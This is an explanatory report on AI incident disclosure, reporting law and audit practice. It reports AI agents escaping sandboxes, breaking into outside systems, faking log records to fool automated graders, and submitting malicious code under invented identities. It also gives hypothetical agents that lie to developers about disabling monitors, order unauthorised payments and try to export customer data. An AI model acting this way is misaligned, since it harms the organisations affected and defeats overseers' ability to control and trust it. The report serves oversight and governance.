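OpenAI and the investigators seem to disagree about the logs. OpenAI writes that the tampering it observed did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. The investigators found that about 7 per cent of the records they received contained actions or results that an agent had faked. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' preparations for them were visible in the records. OpenAI may mean that its monitors could still see what the agents were doing. The two reports came out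 on the same day, so neither resolves the difference.

The records were too long for the investigators to read in the time available, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were running the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in its reading that took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not see it lie, but they could not rule that out.

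The investigation's terms are also open to criticism. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings in May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The seven agreed questions cover which models took part and how they behaved. They exclude how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated and whether its planned changes are adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information. The investigators admit that, when deciding on drafting and redactions, they considered keeping good relationships and not discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

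Some of these concerns have good answers. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed in advance that they could describe the scope and terms. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions marked in the text. They asked for more data and got it. They also published findings that fit poorly with OpenAI's account of the motive and the logs.

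These answers make the investigators' published findings easier to trust, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their report is therefore not independent confirmation that OpenAI's controls now work or that its models will make fewer attempts.

### How the other disclosures compare

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. The models had outside network access because of a setup error, though the headline *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) suggests that they broke out. Network isolation also failed in OpenAI's tests, but there the agents defeated a barrier that was in place. OpenAI therefore needs a stronger barrier, whereas Anthropic needs to check that the barrier is there.

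Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added the fourth incident. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. In the wider search of 481 million records, a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic therefore relied on its own model to find its models' misconduct, much as OpenAI's investigators did.

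The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident in August. According to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026), Mythos 5 was trying in July to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack did not succeed. AISI and Anthropic published further analyses on 23 October.

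*Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says that in another incident OpenAI's agents hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters did in early September.

| Report | Severity | Impact | Control performance | Model fix | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
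| OpenAI, 21 July, updated to 29 July | Harm occurred | Hugging Face's systems; four accounts on other services | Sandbox failed; Hugging Face stopped the attack | Says alignment must improve, without a specific fix | CrowdStrike, a security company; METR and Redwood |
| Anthropic, 30 July | Harm occurred | Three organisations' systems | Isolation failed because of a setup error | Cause given as mainly operational | Anthropic prepared records for METR in August |
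| Anthropic, 9 September | Harm occurred | Outside systems in a fourth incident | Same setup error; first search missed some records | Newer models did better in simulation, but still at worrying rates | Agreement with METR |
| AISI, August, with follow-ups in October | Near miss | Failed attack on a real software project | Anthropic's general-release safeguards were off | Attempt rates compared between models | AISI ran the test and investigated |
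| OpenAI's wiki incident, September | Harm occurred | A wiki and other websites | Not known | Not known | Reuters made it public |

OpenAI's first post also shows why early reports need visible corrections. On 21 July, OpenAI described the main model as an "even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it added that the model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. The update appears above the original text, so readers can see what changed. The change matters because an upcoming product with this tendency would be a more urgent risk to customers than a prototype locked in storage.

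The October analysis of Mythos 5 gives the underlying rates, which OpenAI's hundredfold claim lacks. Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. Because the replays started partway through the run, these figures don't predict how often the models would attack a real project in normal use. They also don't show what a particular change in training achieved, since the models differ in many ways.

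OpenAI's other July post, about its model for long tasks, reported an improvement in the safeguards but no measured effect of the extra training.

Comparing companies based on these reports would be unreliable. The wiki incident shows that a company can publish a long and fairly candid report about one event without disclosing another.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic's September agreement with METR has broader terms than the investigation at OpenAI. According to The Straits Times, METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Earlier records should help establish whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, a question the investigators at OpenAI could not examine.

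METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents by early November 2026. It did publish two other reviews of Anthropic, and readers could easily mistake either for the result of the inquiry. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section of the company's risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from that report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic asked for small wording changes and removed nothing.

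METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. Under the assessment's terms, METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this removal, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

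If the incident report follows the same pattern, readers may learn what METR concluded about the cause but be unable to check the reasoning. For a claim that a model fix works, METR would then need to publish at least the number of runs and the attempt rates before and after the fix. Those figures should reveal little that a competitor could use.

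## What laws and standard forms ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose what to publish about the incidents of 2026. Reporting laws in the EU, California and New York leave companies less choice, but they cover few companies and mostly apply only after serious harm. The wholesaler would almost certainly not have to report its £40,000 payment under any of these laws, because it does not supply a high-risk AI system or develop very large models.

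### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that supply AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring or dispatching ambulances. A provider must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred (European Commission, *Article 73*). If the organisation using the system can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, it takes over the provider's duties, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

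The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it has established a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a link is enough to require a report. It is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. Because the link is between the system and the harm, a provider can't delay its report until it knows why the agent acted as it did. It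 may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay. The investigation must include a risk assessment and corrective action, but Article 73 doesn't specify whether to change the model, a control or both. The provider must also inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. An engineer who rewrites the system prompt to see whether the behaviour stops could breach this rule if no copy of the original remains. Suspending the agent and saving its model version, prompt and control settings avoids the problem.

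The starting date is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. But amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendments left the reporting deadlines in Article 73 unchanged. Because the article covers only high-risk systems, it probably has little practical effect until the later dates. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the requirements for high-risk systems.

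The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments. A final version may have since replaced the draft.

Where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, as critical infrastructure does, Article 73 would require providers to report only violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*. They would report other incidents through the sector's own channel, using its own form.

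### General-purpose models in the EU

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) does not deal with these models. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, so the delay for high-risk systems doesn't affect it.

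Providers can show that they comply by following the safety chapter of the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises the chapter's reporting commitment. A report must cover the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. It is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The provider then sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

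As under Article 73, the shortest deadline is for disruption of critical infrastructure. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists a five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach. This limit is important for agents because they can break into a system without injuring anyone or destroying anything.

The deadline for the final report depends on what "resolved" means. If a company treats an incident as resolved once the harm has stopped, the report could be due before the company has evidence that a model fix works, because retraining and testing a model can take longer than 60 days. In that case, the company should report the corrective action as open.

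Companies that sign the Code must also look for incidents outside their own logs, such as in news reports and incident databases, and give users and other companies a way to report them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential to track relevant information before a serious incident occurs, because early signs are scattered and easily lost. A log of blocked attempts is an obvious place to find such signs, even if no single entry requires a report.

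### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the law, applies the reporting duty to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

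The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (its internal parameters), changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, under certain conditions.

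A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

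These thresholds exclude some alarming events. If an agent copied its own weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt, the first category would not apply. The developer would have to report the event only if it met the fourth category's conditions.

The report can be very short. It must give the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to give the cause, describe how any control performed, or list corrective measures. The developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but the law doesn't require one.

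New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. The New York State Senate's text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's four categories and requires the same four items in a report. But developers have only 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has.

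According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The New York office that will receive the reports can also add reporting requirements, so it could require developers to submit control tests and attempt rates without a new law.

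### When a model deceives its developer

The fourth category in both state laws can apply before any harm occurs. It has four conditions:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The way it happens demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

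Suppose a developer's own coding agent tries to switch off the software that monitors other agents. A permission rule blocks the change, so the monitor keeps running, and the agent then tells staff that it left the software alone. The first two conditions are probably met, although a lawyer might argue that a model has to succeed before it "subverts" anything. The wording describes the purpose of the deception, which suggests that a failed attempt can count.

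The last condition is the hardest to apply, because the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material or what to compare it with. A developer would need to show what the agent could have done without monitoring and which other barriers remained, much as it would when rating potential severity. The event probably wouldn't qualify if the agent could only edit a test website, but it might if the agent could run cyberattacks from thousands of machines.

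The exception for evaluations may not cover the agents that tampered with logs. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation of whether models could exploit software, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. However, the agents were trying to trick an automated scorer, which arguably isn't a control or a monitor, and regulators would still have to find a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public accounts don't settle whether the clause applied.

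The clause also covers only deception of the developer. If the wholesaler's agent lies to the wholesaler, the first condition isn't met, even though the same tendency might be dangerous in the developer's own systems. The developer may never learn of the lie unless the wholesaler passes on the logs.

### Three events under four sets of rules

Suppose a frontier developer also sells an agent that sorts emergency calls and sends out ambulances, which makes it the provider of a high-risk system in the EU. Three things go wrong on different days:

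- The agent tries to delete waiting calls, and a permission rule refuses.
- The agent enters a hospital's computer system without permission and reads some patients' records before staff stop it.
- The agent deletes a call, no ambulance goes out, and the caller dies.

The table assumes that each set of rules is in force and applies to this developer:

| Rules | Attempt blocked outright | Stopped after partial access | Caller dies |
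|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report | Report within 15 days if the access infringed fundamental-rights obligations | Report within 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | No report | Possibly a serious cybersecurity breach, with a five-day limit | Report within 10 days |
| SB 53 | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies | Report within 15 days if loss of control caused the death |
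| RAISE Act | Only if the deception clause applies | Only if the deception clause applies | Report within 72 hours if loss of control caused the death |

In the EU, the hospital break-in is the uncertain case. Infringing fundamental-rights obligations is enough to require a report, so exposing private medical records might count even if no patient is harmed further. California doesn't require a report of the same break-in unless the agent also deceived its developer.

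Even the death may not clearly require a report in the two states. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". If the agent knowingly ignored an order to leave the queue alone, the term fits well. If it mistook the call for a duplicate, the developer could argue that the software malfunctioned while still under control. Whether the law requires a report can therefore depend on the finding about why the agent acted, and the developer has an interest in that finding. Article 73 avoids this problem because it covers any malfunction that leads to a death.

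### The standard forms

Forms determine much of what companies write in mandatory and voluntary incident reports. None of the main forms appears to have separate fields for how each control performed and what the company changed in the model.

The European Commission's *Reporting Template* (2025), a draft for high-risk systems, comes closest to separating corrections from corrective actions. It has one box for remedial actions after the incident and another for the provider's initial "corrective and/or preventive" actions. Later boxes cover planned investigations and, in the final report, possible root causes. But a provider could write "problem fixed" in the box for initial actions without saying whether it had extended a permission rule or retrained the model.

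The Commission published a second form, for general-purpose models, on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* notes that its fields follow the Code of Practice. A reporter could describe a failed safeguard under root cause analysis, and could list both changes to controls and fixes to the model under corrective actions.

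The OECD's framework has 29 criteria. Sidhu and colleagues describe its questions about whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, whether people relied on it too much, misused it or made a mistake, and what failed in the data, the model or the wider system. These questions separate causes in the model from causes around it, but Sidhu and colleagues mention no similar separation for remedies.

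The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes standard components rather than a finished form: the type of incident, technical data, the people and organisations affected, the context, and the harm, including its severity, how often it occurs and whether it can be remedied. Drawing on CSET's work, Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of existing safeguards and later changes to them. Such records could show an investigator whether a control was on, but not whether it worked.

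| Form | Causes | Nearest place for control performance | Nearest place for a model fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, high-risk systems (draft) | Likely cause first, root causes in the final report | Root causes | Corrective and preventive actions |
| Commission, general-purpose models | Chain of events and root cause analysis | Root cause analysis | Corrective actions |
| OECD, 29 criteria | Direct or contributing cause; data, model and system failures | System failures | None described |
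| CSET components | Technical data and context | Records of safeguards | None described |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Suspected contributing factors | Optional box for known safeguards | None |

Sidhu and colleagues base their own template on five principles: reports should be iterative, pragmatic, open about uncertainty, unambiguous and analysable. Unambiguous means that questions suggest specific factors, such as data or governance, instead of just asking for the likely cause. Analysable means that computers can read the reports, so that researchers can add more detailed categories later. A researcher could then sort thousands of old reports into control repairs and model fixes, but only if the reporters had described what they changed.

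The template solves one problem with the Commission's form by defining the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. This definition works well for an outage but badly when a permission rule has refused an agent's command, because nothing stopped functioning and the agent may try again.

Blocked attempts are awkward to enter elsewhere too. The reporter must say who or what the incident affected and choose at least one type of harm, such as physical, financial or reputational. No option covers harm that could have happened but didn't, so the reporter would have to use "Other". The list of intended uses includes facial recognition and conversational AI but not agents.

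Companies can still record the two findings separately on a form that doesn't require it. For the deleted emergency call, the provider might fill in the Commission's draft like this:

| Box | Entry |
|---|---|
| Remedial actions | Agent suspended at 14:20. Staff checked every open call by hand |
| Initial corrective and preventive actions | Control: permission rule extended to single-call deletions, with no misses in 300 varied tests. Model: no change yet |
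| Further investigations | Replay the saved run 200 times with the old and new instructions to compare attempt rates |
| Root causes (final report) | Why the agent deleted the call: unknown. Why the rule missed it: it covered only bulk deletions |

An authority reading this entry would know that the agent will probably keep trying to delete calls and that safety depends on the extended rule.

### Should companies have to report near misses?

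CSET argues that reporting should be mandatory for all incidents, whatever their severity, and for near misses. The EU chose to require reports only of serious incidents. Sidhu and colleagues treat the right scope of reporting as an open question.

The main argument for including near misses is that they give earlier warning. Suppose five companies rent the same model, and each company's controls block two attempts by the model to delete a database. Each company has weak evidence of a problem, but a regulator who receives all ten reports can ask the developer to investigate before a sixth company with a weaker control loses its data. Sidhu and colleagues cite a related argument about harms that look insignificant one at a time but are severe when added together.

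Reporting blocked attempts could be a large burden. If 2,000 companies each reported 10 a month, the regulator would receive 20,000 reports. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 5,000 hours a month, the work of about 30 full-time staff. Companies would also have to spend time writing the reports. Software could do some of the sorting, but it might discard the unusual report that mattered most.

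More reports wouldn't necessarily improve understanding of incidents. A company worried about a fine may report every "access denied" message with no explanation, while a company with poor monitoring has nothing to report and looks safe. A duty to report every detected attempt could also discourage companies from monitoring for attempts.

Companies also worry that their reports will be used against them. Reporting a serious incident under the EU's rules for general-purpose models is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, but state officials may pass the reports to other agencies, and the exemption doesn't by itself prevent a court from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit.

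Developers that leave out near misses still face some legal risk. SB 53 prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that told the public it had fixed a dangerous tendency, when it knew only that a control had blocked one attempt, might struggle to show that the claim was reasonable.

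An earlier bill in the New York State Senate had a broader trigger. It defined a safety incident as one of several kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". One kind was a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, so some blocked attempts could have qualified. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version adopted California's definition. Hochul was objecting to the act as a whole, but her criticism fits this clause well, because a developer could reasonably wonder which of its agent's thousands of odd actions were evidence of increased risk.

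A narrower duty would avoid much of the burden. Companies could be required to report a near miss individually only if its potential severity was very high and few tested barriers remained. For other near misses, they could send periodic totals of runs, attempts, known misses, and changes to controls and models. Regulators could then follow both the attempt rate and the miss rate without reading 20,000 accounts of refused commands. Companies that don't look for attempts would still appear safer in these totals, so the regulator would also need to know how each company searched.

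SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The law doesn't require attempt rates in these summaries, but developers may include them.

Nobody yet has good evidence of how mandatory near-miss reporting would work for AI, so both sides rely heavily on experience in other industries. The deception clause is a small trial of the idea. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the incidents it has reviewed. If it counts deception cases separately, outsiders will at least learn whether developers ever report an event before it causes harm.

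## How risk and audit functions use the report

AI laws probably won't require the wholesaler to send anyone its reports on blocked actions, so their main users will be its own risk managers and auditors.

### The Three Lines Model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, describes how organisations can divide this work in its Three Lines Model. The IIA's *Statements of Position* dates the current version to 8 July 2026. At the wholesaler, the three lines might look like this:

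| Line | Who | Work on an incident |
|---|---|---|
| First: runs the agent and owns the risk | The payments team and its engineers | Stop the agent, write the report, carry out the corrective actions |
| Second: advises, monitors and challenges | The risk manager | Question the ratings, compare incidents across teams, update the risk estimates |
| Third: checks independently | The internal auditor | Test the evidence and report to the board |

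Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that internal audit may also give advice, as long as it makes no decisions and takes on no management responsibility. An auditor who chose the wording of a new system prompt would later have to audit their own work.

For incident reports, the risk manager and the auditor usually start from records that the first line keeps. If the payment software fails to log an order, all three lines can miss it. Until 2020 the IIA called this model the Three Lines of Defence, according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026). That name could wrongly suggest three separate barriers, each catching what the previous one missed.

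The lines also overlap. Internal Auditor's *The Three Lines Intertwined* describes people in operational teams who test controls, and second-line testing groups that work much like auditors. For an incident report, the tester's department matters less than whether the tester wrote the rule or answers to someone who wants it to pass.

Sharing findings between the lines is harder in practice than in the model. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells audit software. Sixty per cent of their organisations had not started to combine the three functions' work or were at an early stage, and 9 per cent had a mature arrangement.

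### What the risk manager updates

Most companies keep a risk register, a list of what could go wrong with an estimate of how likely and how serious each item is. A report with separate findings changes separate entries in the register:

| Finding in the report | Entry it updates | Payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Likelihood before controls | 10 attempts a month |
| Miss rate | Control rating | 5% missed |
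| Potential severity | Impact | £40,000 a payment |

Multiplying the three figures gives an expected loss of £20,000 a month. If the wholesaler runs other agents on the same model, the attempt rate may apply to them too. The miss rate applies only to agents whose payments go through the same rule.

A risk manager who estimates likelihood from past losses can count the control twice. After two months without a stray payment, the manager may rate the likelihood "rare" and the payment rule "strong", even though losses are rare because the rule works.

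ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, has requirements that support the separate entries. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts its text unchanged. Organisations must assess each risk's consequences for individuals and societies as well as for themselves, and its realistic likelihood where applicable. Repeated assessments should produce comparable results. Organisations must reassess their risks when significant changes occur, which arguably includes a new version of the agent's model. A designated manager must approve any residual risk.

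Near misses become more useful when the risk manager counts them every month and sets a threshold. If the payment agent averages 10 attempts a month and the attempts are independent, chance alone would produce 18 or more in about 1.4 per cent of months, or once in six years. If the attempt rate doubled, the count would reach 18 in about 70 per cent of months. A threshold of 18 therefore gives few false alarms and would probably reveal a doubling within a month or two. The threshold has to rise if the wholesaler uses the agent more.

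A sudden drop also deserves attention, because two or fewer attempts would occur by chance only about once in 30 years. The model may have improved, but the payment rule may also have stopped logging its refusals, or somebody may have switched the rule off. The risk manager should check the latest staged test before concluding that the model has improved.

### ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2

Clause 10.2 of the standard requires an organisation to control and correct any nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) and deal with the consequences. The organisation must then decide whether to remove the causes, so that the failure does not "recur or occur elsewhere". It must make this decision by reviewing the event, establishing its causes, and finding out whether similar failures exist or could occur. It must take any action needed, review whether each action was effective, and change its management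 system if necessary. It must also keep evidence of what happened, what it did and the results.

The requirement to review "any corrective action taken" bears most directly on blocked attempts. If the wholesaler extends its payment rule and rewrites its system prompt, it has taken two corrective actions, and a successful test of the rule doesn't satisfy the requirement to review the prompt change.

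A blocked attempt is a nonconformity only if it breaks one of the organisation's requirements. If the wholesaler's policy only forbids payments to unapproved accounts, a refused order breaks no requirement, and clause 10.2 doesn't apply. If the policy also forbids agents from ordering such payments, the refused order is a nonconformity. A company that wants to learn from blocked actions should therefore write requirements for what its agents do, as well as for what its controls let through.

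The clause also requires corrective actions to be appropriate to the effects of the nonconformity. A manager could argue that a blocked order had no effects and needs no action. The wholesaler can settle the argument in advance by stating in its own procedure that potential severity counts.

The standard defines a control as any measure that maintains or modifies risk, including policies and practices, so a system prompt would qualify. A certification auditor may therefore accept a rewritten prompt as a repaired control unless the incident report specifies which rate the new prompt is meant to change.

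### What the auditor tests

Suppose the payment software logged 120 refusals last year. The auditor should draw 30 at random from that log and look for the incident report on each. Sampling from the incident reports instead would miss any refusal that nobody reported. Even if all 30 have proper reports, as many as nine of the 120 could still lack one. The auditor should also read every report with a high potential severity, since a random sample could easily miss the only serious one.

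To find payments that the rule missed, the auditor needs the comparison with the bank's ledger instead.

Next, the auditor repeats the control test with new cases. Suppose the payments team reported 300 staged orders without a miss, and the auditor's 60 orders produce three misses. A rule that misses 1 per cent of such orders would miss three or more out of 60 only about 2 per cent of the time. Either the rule has changed since the team's test, or the team left out a type of order that the auditor included.

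Each corrective action marked as done also needs an audit trail, because the "done" status shows only that somebody changed it. The auditor looks for the record of the change, confirms that the changed version is now in use, and checks that the tests took place after the change, against a pass mark set before testing.

The auditor should recommend reopening an action if any of these is missing or if the model has changed since the test. When the owner reopens the action, the risk manager has to restore the old figure in the register, because the lower one depended on evidence that has turned out to be inadequate.

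### A blocked export in two sentences

The wholesaler also has a customer-support agent. On 3 August it tries to export 4,200 customer records to an outside service, and a network rule denies the transfer. The team files this report:

> The support agent tried to export customer records, and the network rule blocked it. There was no impact, and we have updated the prompt.

Both sentences may be true, but they omit the number of records, whether the agent had tried before, and whether anything else would have stopped the export. "No impact" covers only actual severity. "Updated the prompt" describes a change without showing that it had any effect, but a reader may still assume that the agent has stopped trying.

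A standard form would help only in part. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* includes a timeline, a root cause, tests to verify a fix, and a table of actions, each with an owner, a due date and a status. But it has a single severity scale, on which this event would probably rank third of four, as an anomaly with "no confirmed harm". The action table has no column for the evidence needed to close an action, and the workflow doesn't distinguish a change to a control from a change to the model.

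### The same export in full

Five weeks later, a complete report might begin like this:

| Part | Entry on 7 September |
|---|---|
| Event | At 10:14 on 3 August, the agent tried to send 4,200 customers' records to an outside file-sharing service. A member of staff had asked it why deliveries were late. The agent was allowed to read the records but not to send them out |
| Definition of an attempt | Any order to send customer records outside the company |
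| Response | Alert at 10:17; an engineer read it at 10:58 and suspended the agent at 11:05. Service resumed on 6 August |
| Actual severity | No records left the company (known, from the internet provider's traffic record). Customers waited longer for replies for three days |
| Potential severity | Disclosure of 4,200 customers' names, addresses and orders |
| Earlier attempts | Five in the previous 90 days, all denied, none reported. Six in about 120,000 runs makes 1 in 20,000 |
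| Cause | Contributory factor: an instruction to include supporting data with every answer. The agent tried again in 31 of 100 replays with the instruction and 4 of 100 without it. Root cause unknown |

The report then covers each control:

| Control | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Network rule | Prevented the export | In a copy of the system with invented records, the export failed with the rule on and succeeded with it off |
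| Alert to the engineer on call | Would have come too late without the rule | The export took less than a minute in the copy; the engineer read the alert after 41 minutes |
| Limit on records per run | Absent | The agent could read the whole customer database |

Staged exports then exposed a gap. The network rule stopped all 300 uploads but none of 30 email attachments, a type of transfer it didn't cover. The agent had never tried to send records by email, but the wholesaler had no reason to think it never would. The report lists three actions:

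| | Network rule | Record limit | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Control repair | New control | Model fix |
| Change | Covers email attachments | At most 50 customers' records a run | Instruction to include supporting data removed |
| Owner | Head of network security | Database manager | Head of customer service |
| Tester | Engineer from the payments team | Engineer from the payments team | Risk manager |
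| Due | 7 September | 30 September | 6 November |
| Closure criterion | No misses in 300 varied exports of each type; four weekly tests passed | 100 staged reads above the limit all refused; ordinary enquiries unaffected | At most 12 attempts in 200 runs of unseen situations; at most 1 in 120,000 live runs; resolved enquiries fall by no more than 1 percentage point |
| Evidence so far | No misses in 600 exports; all four weekly tests passed | None yet | 6 attempts in 200 runs, against 44 with the old prompt; none in 40,000 live runs; no fall in resolved enquiries |
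| Status | Closed 7 September | Open | Open |

The prompt looks promising, since attempts in the unseen situations fell about sevenfold. The live result is weaker evidence, because the old prompt would have led to about two attempts in 40,000 runs on average, and to none about 14 per cent of the time. Over 120,000 runs, an agent that hadn't improved would have a 2 per cent chance of meeting the limit, while one that had improved sevenfold would have about an 80 per cent chance.

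Until then, the report assumes the old rate of two attempts a month. The rule's miss rate could be as high as 1 per cent, so the wholesaler should expect at most one successful export in about four years. The head of customer service accepts that risk until 6 November.

### What each reader takes from it

The head of customer service learns that she can keep using the agent, because the network rule has passed its tests for both kinds of transfer. She can't yet tell customers that the agent has stopped trying to export their data.

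The risk manager raises the likelihood from no known attempts to two a month and enters the impact as 4,200 records. The impact should fall to 50 records a run once the database limit works. The five earlier refusals may worry him more than the sixth, because they show that nobody was reading the network log. He might set a threshold of six attempts a month. If the average stays at two, six or more would occur by chance in about 1.7 per cent of months.

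The internal auditor asks why those five refusals had no reports, repeats some of the staged exports and compares the live prompt with the one the risk manager tested. She makes a note to return after 6 November. The model's developer gets a reproducible case and can check whether other customers see the same behaviour.

The board needs to know only that no customer data left the company, that a tested rule now covers both routes, and that the agent may still try about twice a month. The two-sentence report would have given the board only the first of these facts.

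### Auditors from outside

Some of the largest AI developers will also need an external auditor. Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement applies to large frontier developers, with the same revenue and computing thresholds as in California. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later.

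The developer must hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance with the Act and the internal controls it uses to comply. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The audit report must explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

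California and New York also require published safety frameworks, but neither state yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow them, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois uses auditors to check compliance, though an auditor who confirms it won't necessarily have tested a model fix. The Illinois Act requires a developer's framework to cover how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If the framework requires only that staff review each incident, the developer could comply by reviewing a blocked attempt and closing it the same day.

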